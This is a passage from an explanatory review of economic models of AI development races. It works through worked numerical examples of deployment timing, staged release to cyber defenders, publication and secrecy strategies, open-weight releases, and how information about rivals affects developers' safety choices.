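The best deployment date for the developer may not be the best for society. A developer has a reason to hurry if it pays for only part of the harm, and a reason to delay if it collects only part of the benefit. If customers gain as much as the developer earns, Choi and colleagues' condition implies that these reasons balance when the developer pays for half of the total harm, and that it deploys too readily if it pays less.

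### How a rival removes it

Now suppose there are two such developers, both with perfect tests. Their systems rely on the same methods, so either both are safe or both are unsafe. If both developers deploy in the same period, they split the profit or loss equally. If only one deploys early and its system is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other arrives. The table gives one developer's expected payoff:

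| Early deployer's later market share | Both early | Early, rival waits | Waits, rival early | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 16 | 24 | 30 | both wait |
| 75% | 20 | 25 | 15 | 30 | both early, or both wait |
| 90% | 20 | 34 | 6 | 30 | both early |
| 100% | 20 | 40 | 0 | 30 | both early |

A company that owned both developers would wait in every row. But once the early deployer's share exceeds about 83%, each developer does better by deploying early whatever its rival does, and both end up with 20 instead of 30. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the market gets closer to winner-take-all, but it can happen before the market reaches that point.

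If the share is between about 67% and 83%, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. In the 75% row, a developer will wait if it trusts its rival to wait, but will deploy if it expects its rival to deploy, because being left behind would reduce its payoff from 20 to 15. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by the fear of missing out. A developer that cares only about being first would deploy early in every row, whatever it expects its rival to do.

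Part of this fear comes from how the model divides losses. When two developers both deploy unsafe systems, each loses half of what one would lose alone, so a developer risks less by following a rival into the market. If each lost the full 200, deploying alongside a rival would have an expected payoff of −20. Both developers would then wait in the 75% row, and only one would deploy early in the 90% row.

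Similar technology makes a race more likely. If the two systems' safety were independent, both would be safe only 36% of the time instead of 60%. An early deployer would then less often have a safe competitor to keep out, so even with a 90% share, both waiting would again be an equilibrium.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* models systems that improve the longer firms develop them. It also finds that, in the symmetric equilibrium, firms release their systems earlier than would be best for society.

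### Waiting for a rival to experiment

Competition can also make developers deploy later than would be most profitable for them jointly. When tests are imperfect, a developer can learn more by watching what happens to its rival's customers. Suppose an early deployer keeps 60% of the market and the other figures stay the same:

| Unsafe systems that tests catch | Both early | Early, rival waits | Waits, rival early | Both wait | Equilibrium |
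|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 16 | 24 | 9.6 | one early |
| 85% | 20 | 16 | 24 | 18.9 | both wait |
| 100% | 20 | 16 | 24 | 30 | both wait |

In the 85% row, each developer would earn slightly more if both deployed early. But each would rather let the other go first, because it would then know whether its own system was safe before entering the market. As a result, both wait and learn nothing from the market. Even when a developer can't learn about its own system from a rival's experience, it may wait in the hope that the rival will fail and leave the market.

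Such a delay costs the developers money, but it may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that welfare is highest when nobody deploys in the first period, if a disaster would do enough harm to society and the two periods have similar weight.

They divide the possibilities into three regimes, according to how likely a system is to be unsafe. Suppose an unsafe system costs as much as a safe one earns in a period, and an early deployer keeps 75% of the market:

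- If the chance that a system is unsafe is between 50% and 60%, a race to the bottom can occur.
- Between 60% and 73%, developers may hold back because each is waiting for the other to experiment.
- Above 73%, nobody deploys in the first period, and that is also the most profitable choice for the developers jointly.

Within the lower two ranges, the outcome also depends on how good the tests are and how closely the systems' risks are related. As the early deployer's share approaches 100%, the range of risks in which developers race extends to about 67%. These boundaries assume that developers avoid a race driven by fear of missing out whenever waiting is also an equilibrium. Without that assumption, races can occur at higher risks too.

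A developer that lets a rival deploy first can learn from the rival's accident only if it survives the accident itself. Waiting offers no protection against a disaster that would ruin both developers.

### The suicide region

Tan builds a model around a disaster of this kind. The developer that deploys first has an expected payoff of

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other developer has an expected payoff of

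SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of the prize, and S is the share of it that goes to the developer that didn't deploy first. In a winner-take-all race, S is zero. The safety level is π, D is the loss each developer suffers in a disaster, and I is the cost of deploying.

To decide whether to go first, a developer compares the two payoffs. Both contain the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

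(1 − 2S)πV − I

Going first is better when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), but a developer that goes first expects a profit only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the values between these thresholds the suicide region, because there each developer prefers to go first even though it expects a loss.

In the earlier example, where the system was 70% safe, a disaster cost each developer 300, deploying cost 10 and the loser got nothing, the region ran from about 14 to 143. If the disaster cost 3,000, the region would run from 14 to 1,300. Tan's paper gives a condition for the region's existence that includes V, but the two thresholds imply a condition without V, which is that (1 − 2S)(1 − π)D must exceed SI. In a winner-take-all race, any shared disaster meets this condition.

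Sharing the prize removes the region only if the shares are nearly equal. In the example, giving the other developer 30% moves the region up, to between 36 and 204. It disappears when that developer's share reaches about 47%.

A penalty paid only by the developer that deploys also changes the decision, because it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the right penalty for a disaster is twice D. At that level, no developer in the example would deploy for a prize below about 271, the point where the expected prize covers both developers' expected losses. A developer would have to hand over the money before deploying, because a disaster might leave nobody to collect it. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller sum would still encourage some caution.

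The region is a problem because waiting would make the system safer. In Tan's model, the safety level after τ years of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is now the speed of learning. If λ is 0.6, two years of research make a system about 70% safe, and a third year makes it about 83% safe. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 300 in a disaster, the third year turns an expected loss of about 30 into an expected gain of about 24. A developer would therefore wait if nobody could overtake it, but not if it expected a rival to deploy immediately.

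### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

As the earlier example showed, the disaster cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway, and just as unsafely. Suppose a developer believes that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability q, and that otherwise both will get 0. If the winner takes everything, deploying is better only if

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

With a prize of 100 and the other figures from the example, a developer should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 33% likely to deploy. If the loss from the disaster is 3,000 instead of 300, the threshold rises to 93%.

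In Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons, a country that doesn't strike first gets a payoff of 0, because the other side is also holding back, and the threshold for attacking rises with the losses a war would cause. Tan treats AI differently because the race has already begun, so a rival's acceleration is the default. Abraham and colleagues, whose model does allow cooperation, study the choice before the race starts. The disagreement is therefore about how rivals will behave, which the algebra can't settle. If each side expects the other to deploy, that expectation can lead both to deploy.

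Now suppose the rival will certainly deploy, but will take longer and reach a safety level of 80%. Going first then increases the chance of a disaster by ten percentage points. In the example, going first is still worthwhile if the loss from a disaster is 300, but not if it is more than 600.

Even firms that know they have a rival don't always rush. Tan cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which two firms may both delay a winner-take-all investment because the technology is so uncertain. Tan also accepts that a developer would weigh costs and benefits normally if it could verify that its rival was far from ready. The danger of haste would return near the end of the race, when a follower that saw its rival about to deploy might release an unsafe system first.

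### Public or internal deployment

In these models, a developer benefits from its system only if it enters the market. But a system that can do AI research is also useful to the company that built it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would sell such systems or keep them for internal use.

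The most common reason for internal deployment, raised in 12 of 25 interviews, was that selling the system would help competitors. Another, raised in ten, was that computing power is scarce, and a company can't use the same chips both to serve customers and to run its own research. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A third reason, raised in six, was that others might misuse the system or copy it, for instance through distillation.

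The need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews as a reason to deploy publicly. Customers also know things that an AI company doesn't, so they may find valuable uses for a system that the company would miss. They supply data too, and may be reluctant to switch once they are used to one company's system. Some interviewees doubted that a company could keep its advantage anyway, because employees change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries.

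A developer's aim affects how it weighs these reasons. Suppose a developer and its rival are each seeking a breakthrough, which arrives at random at a rate of 0.2 a year. If the developer uses its current model only for its own research, its rate rises to 0.3 and its chance of winning is 60%. If it sells the model, it earns 30, but its own rate stays at 0.2 because its chips are serving customers. The rival uses the model too, which raises the rival's rate to 0.25. The developer's chance of winning is then 0.2/0.45, or 44%.

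A developer that maximises its chance of winning keeps the model internal. If the prize is 100 and the loser gets nothing, a developer that maximises its expected payoff sells the model, because an expected prize of 44 plus 30 in sales revenue is more than the expected prize of 60 from keeping it internal. It would keep the model internal if winning were worth at least 193 more than losing. Developers that expect today's market to continue therefore have more reason to sell than developers that expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage.

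Selling can also be the best way to win. If the developer could spend its revenue on enough extra computing power to raise its rate above 0.375, it would be more likely to win than if it deployed only internally. It may also need revenue to stay in the race. If there were a 30% chance that investors would abandon a company with nothing to sell, a developer that deployed only internally would win 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the time, less often than if it sold.

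A company can keep its best model for research and sell a smaller model trained from it, which brings in revenue while giving rivals less to copy.

Field and colleagues got a clear answer from 20 of the 25 researchers they interviewed. Half of the 20 expected companies to keep their research-capable models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave more qualified answers, with some expecting companies to differ. The abstract makes a broader claim, that 17 of all 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. One interviewee considered internal-only deployment a big risk factor because outsiders would have less information.

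In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The sample wasn't random, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. A single author identified the themes, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. The reasons the researchers gave are therefore more useful than the percentages. The interviews also record what researchers expected companies to do, and most of the researchers wouldn't be making the decision.

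### Selected users first

A developer can also deploy to some outsiders before others. This is useful for systems that help both attackers and defenders, such as a model that finds security flaws in software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new system before attackers get it. The developer may also release the system to everyone at once or to nobody.

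Attackers have less to do than defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. An attacker can also study the patch to find the flaw. Each week, each side attempts one step, and using a better model raises its chance of success.

Landolt and colleagues estimated these chances for five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. For a single flaw, their estimates imply these average times:

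| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Giving everyone the better model speeds up both sides but increases the attacker's lead. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. Withholding it from everyone preserves the attacker's original lead. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that defenders' safety depends more on the gap between the two sides than on how capable the models are.

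With two flaws to fix, the developer's best choice in the model is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and the damage to defenders by about 3.5 units, where one unit is a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. With one flaw, the best period is about 12 weeks. Anthropic chose this kind of release for Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving access only to selected partners, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

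The length of the window is less certain than its benefit. Five simulated security experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances of success from test results. When Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates at random, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But they had no data on what a developer loses by delaying, so they assumed a loss of 0.05 units a week, or 1.2 units over 24 weeks. If the weekly loss were more than about 0.145 units, a 24-week window would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

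Competition could easily raise the cost that much. Landolt and colleagues leave rivalry between developers to future work, but the typical leading model has recently stayed at the top of the Epoch index for only about seven weeks. A rival could also end the window by releasing an equally capable model to everyone. If attackers had to rely on open-weight models, which Epoch AI puts six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, a 24-week window would just fit within that lag.

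The result also depends on the model's assumption that the developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus the loss from delay. A developer that cared only about its own revenue, or only about winning, would gain nothing from delay and would release at once. In practice, it might still prefer to release only to selected users, because they can pay for access, a small group is easier to monitor for copying, and the developer can keep using the AI model for its own research.

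Legal liability could give such a developer or its customers another reason to care. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that searches its software for flaws before an attacker can find them. Early access gives the bank time, and liability for a breach gives it a reason to use that time well. But an attacker that expects the bank to repair its flaws will hurry, so the bank's extra defence may cost more than it saves. Partial liability can therefore be better than full liability when the early-access period is short. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release, or release it to everyone immediately, depending on the value of wider access.

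## Publishing, hiding or opening research

Unlike deployment, which lets outsiders use a system, disclosing technical content helps them build one. When a developer publishes a method or opens a model, rivals save the time needed to develop it themselves. In return, the developer may earn licence fees, persuade a rival to drop out of the race, prevent a rival from patenting an invention, or benefit from outsiders' improvements to what it published. Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the developer is and how much winning is worth.

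### Hiding a faster method

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product, with a fixed prize for the first to succeed. Each firm can develop the product directly with an old method, or first do research to find a faster one. Makers of Covid-19 vaccines had a similar choice. Some used viral vectors, which doctors had already tried against Ebola, and others used messenger RNA, which was faster but not yet in practical use.

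A firm that finds the faster method can hide it or patent it. Patenting reveals the discovery to the rival but lets the firm sell the rival a licence.

Suppose developing the product directly takes four years on average. Finding the faster method takes 20 months, and developing the product with it takes another year. Each firm spends 1 unit of money a year. Firm A has just found the faster method, and firm B hasn't.

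If A patents the method and refuses to license it, B has to go back to the old one and wins 20% of the time. Both firms can do better with a licence, because the race then ends sooner and costs less. A sets a fee that leaves B no better off than it would be without the licence, and keeps the rest of the gain. With the fee included, A's expected payoff is

0.8 × prize − 0.2

If A hides the method, B goes on searching for something that A already has, and wins only 18.75% of the time. A's expected payoff is then

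0.8125 × prize − 0.8125

Hiding the method therefore gives A another 1.25% of the prize but costs it about 0.61 years of one firm's spending, however large the prize is. A does better to patent and license if the prize is worth 20 years of that spending, and to hide the method if it is worth more than 49. On average, the race would last about 16 months if A shared the method and nearly 20 months if A hid it.

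A developer that cares only about its chance of winning would hide the method whatever the prize was worth. Hiding it would give the developer an 81.25% chance, compared with 80% if it patented the method without licensing it and 50% if it sold a licence.

This example assumes that A could keep using its secret method even if B later patented it, a right called a prior-use defence. Kim and Poggi find that firms hide their discoveries only if this defence is strong and the prize is large. In the example, if the defence worked less than about 89% of the time, firms would patent and license their discoveries whatever the size of the prize.

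Secrecy is also worthwhile only if it misleads the rival. If the faster method took less than 18 months to find, B would want to keep searching for it even if it knew that A had succeeded. A would then gain nothing by hiding its success, and would again patent whatever the size of the prize. A two-month difference in B's research time can therefore reverse A's decision.

Kim and Poggi note that a large final reward can also lead firms to withhold earlier discoveries in a 2023 model by Chatterjee and colleagues, where rivals can copy whatever a firm discloses. But Curello (2021), in *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, finds that secrecy can help partners who share a technology. They may all do better if each can hide small improvements, because disclosing one makes the others work less.

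### Revealing a result to make a rival quit

A leader may disclose a result to show that it intends to finish. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader that has completed the first of two research stages and a follower that hasn't. The leader decides whether to pay for the second stage and whether to publish what it has found. The follower can't see whether the leader has continued.

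Suppose the second stage costs 60. A firm's first-stage result is a score from 0 to 100, and its finished product is equally likely to be worth anything between that score and 100. If both firms finish, each earns only 80% of its product's value. A follower with a score of 40 expects a product worth 70. It would gain 10 if it alone finished, but would lose 4 if the leader finished too. It will therefore quit if it believes the leader will continue.

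Publication makes that believable, because a leader that had abandoned the project would have no reason to make even the small effort of publishing. But the follower also learns from the published work. If it can close half the gap between the two scores, a leader that publishes a score of 50 raises the follower's score to 45, and the follower quits because it would still lose 2 by continuing. A leader that publishes a score of 90 raises the follower's score to 65, and the follower stays in because it now expects to gain 6.

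Gill finds that when competition between the finished products is weak and the second stage has a moderate cost, the leader abandons a poor result, publishes a promising one and keeps a very good one secret, unless the follower would learn very little from it. If the second stage is expensive, the leader may publish even its best results, because the follower can't afford to continue even with that help. If competition is strong, the leader may publish nothing, because the follower already assumes that the leader is continuing and publication would only help the follower.

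Gill's model has no prize for finishing first, but strong competition is the case closest to a winner-take-all race. The signal may therefore be least useful in such races.

Companies do announce products long before they are ready. Gill cites research on 123 important software products from 1985 to 1995, which found that companies announced 60% of them at least six months before launch. Boeing named its planned 7E7 airliner in 2003, five years before it was due to enter service, and said the name signalled its commitment. An announcement like this reveals much less than a research paper, so it can discourage rivals without teaching them much.

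A firm can also make a rival quit by hiding its results. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models two firms that don't know whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves it quickly publishes the solution to claim a reward for that stage, while one that solves it later keeps quiet and hopes its rival will give up. A firm that goes long enough without finding a solution leaves the race.

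The rival gives up because the longer it goes without news of a success, the more it doubts that the problem can be solved. If the first stage has an even chance of being solvable, and each firm would solve a solvable stage at a rate of 0.5 a year and announce it at once, that chance falls to 12% after two years without an announcement. Announcing a success would restore the rival's confidence, as the first success did in the search for superconductors. Disclosure may therefore drive out a rival that doubted the leader's commitment, but encourage one to stay if it doubted that the problem could be solved.

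Song and Zhao have to assume that the reward for the first stage is large enough compared with the final prize, because otherwise no firm would disclose. They also find that competition can make success less likely. If the first stage is probably possible but research is expensive, two firms may both quit early for fear of falling behind, whereas a single firm would have been more likely to finish the project.

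### Publishing to block a patent

An invention can be patented only if it is new compared with the prior art, meaning everything already public. A follower can therefore hinder a leader by publishing its own findings, because the leader then has to achieve more before it has anything to patent.

In *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006), firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Publishing sets both firms back, which prolongs the race and gives the follower time to catch up. For example, suppose the leader needs one more success, the follower needs three, and each success is equally likely to go to either firm. The follower then wins 12.5% of the time. If publishing adds one to the number of successes each firm needs, the follower's chance rises to about 19%.

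Bar finds that patient firms publish more. One would expect this if firms care about payoffs, because publishing postpones the prize, and a firm that only maximised its chance of winning would ignore the delay. Bar also finds that publishing can raise a stronger firm's chance of winning, and that firms publish in place of doing some of their research.

There is some evidence that companies act this way. In 2011 the United States changed its law to give patents to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024) finds that after this change firms filed fewer patents in technologies where they lagged behind their peers, and published more scientific papers in those areas to try to block competitors. Publishing is also cheap, as Gill reports that *Research Disclosure*, a service for commercial disclosures, charged $120 a page.

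Blocking an AI developer's patent would do little to slow the developer, because it can use or sell a system without one. If a follower publishes a training method, the leader can still train its next model and keep the weights secret, and may benefit from the method. A developer could publish a method to stop others from patenting it and charging for its use, but that would protect the developer's own work without delaying the leader's.

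In Kim and Poggi's model, the reward for disclosure is licensing, which also depends on patents. Without a patent, a developer needs another way to sell a method without giving it away, such as a contract. Song and Zhao's reward for the first stage could come from a patent, though a scientific reputation might partly replace the patent. Gill's signal doesn't require a patent, but it works only on a rival that is close to quitting.

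Companies have other reasons to publish. *The field factor* lists several, including attracting scientists, gaining access to outside knowledge and improving the company's reputation, and notes that companies publish especially often in AI. Some researchers also want to publish for its own sake. Gans, in earlier work with co-authors, models a firm and its researchers bargaining over whether to keep a discovery secret, patent it, publish it, or both patent and publish it. A developer that bans publication may therefore have to pay its researchers more or lose some of them. If they join a rival, secrecy could reduce the developer's chance of winning.

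### Publishing failures

Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021) find in *Negative results in science* that publishing failed experiments can make society worse off in a winner-take-all race, even though it can save other researchers from repeating them.

In an example with their formulas, two firms can launch the same kind of product, which has an even chance of working. The first firm to launch pays 70 and earns 100 if the product works, while the other earns nothing. If the product has a flaw, each firm's tests find it at a rate of 0.8 a year, and a firm that finds it gives up. A firm breaks even by launching when it is 70% sure that the product works. It would like to wait until it was surer, but its rival would then launch first.

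If firms publish their failures, each learns from the other's tests as well as its own. After about six months without a failure, both reach 70% and launch. If firms hide their failures, neither launches for almost 13 months, and they may wait longer. A firm that sees no launch from its rival doesn't know whether the rival is still testing or has found a flaw and quit. The chance to launch first is then a bad sign, an effect economists call the winner's curse, so firms wait for more evidence of their own.

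Each firm's expected profit is zero whether or not firms publish, because the fear of being second cancels any gain from better information. About 43% of flawed products reach the market either way, and publication only makes the launches happen sooner.

Earlier launches are bad for society if the average launch does more harm than good. With these figures, that happens when a failure harms outsiders more than about 2.3 times as much as a success benefits them. Publishing failures reduces welfare above that ratio and raises it below.

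The loss comes entirely from timing, so someone who gave future harm the same weight as present harm wouldn't mind whether firms published. In the model, firms learn only by waiting for a flaw to appear. Publication could make products safer if a published failure also taught firms how to fix the flaw, but the model doesn't allow for that.

Paying firms to publish their failures wouldn't make them launch later, because the fear of being second would still determine when they launch. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend that governments make competition less winner-take-all before requiring publication. If the second firm to launch earns enough, publishing failures can become the better policy even for a government that is very worried about harm.

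### Opening a model

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers' choice of whether to open their AI models. A developer that opens its model benefits because outsiders may fix bugs, suggest improvements or want to work for it. Its rivals also benefit, because they can learn from the model and build on it.

Call developer i's progress μi. (This μ is unrelated to decisiveness.) The developer's own gain from opening is δi, and Δij is what rival j gains when i opens. Each developer's progress is its starting position plus its own gain, if it opens, plus whatever it gains from rivals that open. Its payoff is

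μi − max μj

where max μj is the progress of its best rival. It therefore maximises its margin.

To derive the rule for opening, hold every rival's choice fixed. If developer i opens, the first term rises by δi. The second rises from max μj to max(μj + Δij), because each rival moves forward by its own Δij and a different rival may now be the best. Opening is worthwhile if

δi ≥ max(μj + Δij) − max μj

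In words, a developer opens if its own gain is at least as large as the rise in its best rival's position. Here is an example with three developers, each of which gains 5 from opening:

| Who opens | Starting position | Gains to rivals | Best rival moves | Does it open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | second 8, third 25 | from 95 to 103 | no, 8 is more than 5 |
| Second | 95 | leader 6, third 20 | from 100 to 106 | no, 6 is more than 5 |
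| Third | 70 | leader 1, second 3 | from 100 to 101 | yes, 1 is less than 5 |

The third developer opens first because the leader would learn little from it, and opening shrinks its deficit from 30 to 26. The leader would lose by opening, because the second developer would gain more from the leader's model than the leader would gain from outsiders. The third developer would gain 25, but this doesn't affect the leader's decision because the third would still be behind the second. Once the third developer has opened, the other two still prefer to stay closed, so this is an equilibrium.

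The result depends on δ, which nobody has measured. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. But a derivative adds to δ only if Alibaba can benefit from it, for example by using it to improve Qwen or by hiring its creator.

In Mladenovic and colleagues' analysis, developers can also open a model partly, for instance by publishing its weights but not everything needed to reproduce it. Suppose a developer at 100 would gain 5 by opening its model fully, a rival at 95 would gain 2, and a rival at 85 would gain 20. If the developer opened the model fully, the weaker rival would catch up and erase its lead of 5. If partial opening gives everyone the same fraction of these gains, the developer does best to open a little over half the model. The two rivals are then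 tied, and the developer's lead over them grows to about 6.7.

If the developers care about scientific progress as a whole, they open too little. In the three-developer example, the equilibrium adds 9 units to their combined progress, while opening all three models would add 78. Mladenovic and colleagues give a condition under which an equilibrium maximises total progress even though some developers stay closed. This condition appears to be mistaken, because if opening a model never sets anyone back, total progress must be highest when everyone opens.

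### When a narrower defeat is worth something

The payoff in Mladenovic and colleagues' model isn't strictly winner-take-all, although they call it that. Under a strict winner-take-all rule, opening would matter only if it changed who finished first. The third developer would get nothing whether it lost by 30 or by 26, so it would have no reason to open. The leader would have no reason to stay closed either, because opening would cut its lead from 5 to 2 but it would still win the whole prize.

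If luck also affected the result, the size of a developer's expected margin would matter because it would change the chance of winning. Suppose only two developers are racing, and luck gives the final gap between them a standard deviation of 20. A follower that reduces its expected deficit from 30 to 26 raises its chance of winning from 6.7% to 9.7%, while a leader whose expected lead falls from 5 to 2 lowers its chance from 60% to 54%. As long as opening research doesn't change the effect of luck, a developer with one rival maximises its chance of winning by maximising its expected margin, so the rule holds.

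The rule is only approximate when there are several rivals. If opening its model moved a distant rival from 70 to 95, the leader would have another serious competitor, even though the second developer would still be its best rival. A developer that maximises its chance of winning may therefore be less willing to open its model than the rule implies.

The margin of a loss could also matter. If customers divide their spending according to each model's quality, a developer earns more by losing by 26 than by 30. If the race has further rounds, a smaller deficit would be easier to make up. A developer may also value the good reputation it gains from opening, which attracts customers even if it never takes the lead. That would give a follower another reason to open, and could lead a secure leader to open as well.

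### Opening a model to keep or lose customers

Openness also affects how easily customers can switch to a competitor. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a developer sells access to a model that a customer pays to adapt for an application. Openness makes this adaptation cheaper, so the customer uses the model more. But the published tools and technical details also make it cheaper to adapt a competing model that arrives in the second period.

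The customer also gains experience, which is useful only if it stays with the first model. It stays if the savings from this experience are at least as large as the savings that the developer's openness gives it on the competing model. The paper's formulas, with figures from one of its examples, give three strategies:

| Value of experience | Fee | Openness, as a share of the maximum | What the customer does |
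|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 100% | leaves |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 22% | stays |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 86% | stays |

When experience is worth little, keeping the customer would cost the developer too much, so it opens the model fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave. When experience is worth more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. When experience is worth more still, the developer charges a low fee to encourage heavy use, which keeps the customer even though the model is fairly open.

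The developer in the first row resembles Mladenovic and colleagues' follower, which opens because it has little to protect. The developer in the last row has no equivalent in their model. It can be open because its customers would find it costly to leave. An outsider who saw only that an AI model was open couldn't tell which reason applied, but the fee would be a clue.

The two models differ because they have different prizes. In this one, all AI models are equally capable and nobody is racing towards a breakthrough, so the developer risks losing a customer rather than its technical lead. A developer could also choose differently for different products, as OpenAI did when it kept its flagship models closed but released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

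Because developers choose the fee and openness together, a law that fixes one may change the other. If the law required full openness in the last row, the developer could no longer keep the customer and would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer would then do 39% less adaptation in the first period and 9% more in the second, when it would switch to the competing model. The paper calls this an openness trap if the early loss to society exceeds the later gain.

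### Openness and the closeness of the race

Besides affecting what each developer earns, openness can change how much the leader can do for safety and still win. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) examines whether openness is good for the world as a whole. The 2017 journal version, *Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warns that sharing source code, scientific findings and possibly information about capabilities could make the race closer around the time when advanced AI arrives. It would then be more likely that winning required giving up any safety method that slowed a developer down or limited its system's performance.

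A developer with a six-month lead can use a safety method that takes four months and still finish first. If published research reduces the lead to two months, the developer has to choose between using the method and finishing first. A smaller lead also reduces safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public. With enmity at 0.5, reducing the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety level from 80% to 20%.

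Bostrom distinguishes between types of openness and considers openness about safety measures and a developer's goals plausibly beneficial. Published safety research can make a rival's system safer without helping the rival win, unless the research also makes systems more capable.

A race can become closer even if the leading developers publish nothing. In the three-developer example, the third developer's open model gives the leader 1 unit and the second developer 3, so the leader's advantage over the second falls from 5 to 3. The third developer has no reason to care about that gap, because it compares itself only with the leader. Open models from followers could therefore reduce the time leaders have for safety work.

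Openness could also bring back competitors that had given up. In Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues' model, a follower quits because the leader has a head start, which publishing the leader's research would remove.

A closer race isn't always more dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, catching up can make a hostile follower less dangerous, so sharing the leader's knowledge with it could reduce the risk. The effect of openness also depends on the leader's aim. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that cares only about its chance of winning has already given up all safety, so openness can't make it less careful.

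## What rivals can observe, and when they can stop

A developer learns how its rivals work from published research. It may also learn how capable their systems are, what evidence of danger they have found, or whether they have stopped. News about capability changes how much safety is worth giving up. Evidence of danger changes how much harm the race seems likely to cause, and news that a rival has stopped can make it worthwhile to stop too.

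### How close the race is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety level) always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* replaces that assumption with the logistic rule, so a team with a lower score can win by luck. When decisiveness, m, is 6, a team that leads by 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning.

Suppose two developers with enmity e know that they are equally capable, and both have chosen a safety level of s. The reasoning is the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by mε/4, so the expected gain is mεes/4 and the expected loss is ε/2. The two are equal when

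s = 2/(me)

If this comes to more than 1, both choose complete safety. When one developer is well ahead, both have less reason to cut safety, because the leader will probably win anyway and the follower will probably lose. With enmity at 0.5, the model gives these chances of a disaster:

| Decisiveness m | Developers are level | One leads by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 60% | 29% |
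| 20 | 80% | 34% |

Making capabilities public therefore relaxes some races and intensifies others. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the overall effect on risk depends on decisiveness. Public information reduces the risk overall when decisiveness is low, because even a race between evenly matched developers is fairly safe, and learning that they are evenly matched adds little danger. When decisiveness is high, such a race is so dangerous that the risk can be lower if each developer knows only its own capability.

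In the plotted example, enmity is 0.9, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and public information becomes the more dangerous condition once m passes 6. The exact threshold deserves little weight. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas cover the extreme case where the higher score always wins, and with the same inputs, the formulas give a risk of about 49% under both conditions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, publicly revealed a narrow Soviet lead in satellites. The United States had not been hurrying, but it launched a satellite less than four months later. These cases show that information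 can change how fast a country works, but they don't measure how much safety anyone gave up.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending heavily. If AI developers also become surer of what works as they approach their goal, knowing each other's capabilities could reduce the risk early in the race and increase it later.

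### Evidence of danger

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) gives each of two AI labs a private warning system. Each lab chooses whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence of danger to the other. Because each fears losing its position in the race, the labs get stuck with risk thresholds that are too high, and they don't act together even on a compelling warning.

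For example, two labs compete for a prize of 100, and there is a chance d that the winner's system will cause a disaster and destroy the prize. A safety project removes that danger from a lab's own system and costs 5. If only one lab does the project, it falls behind, and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 30%.

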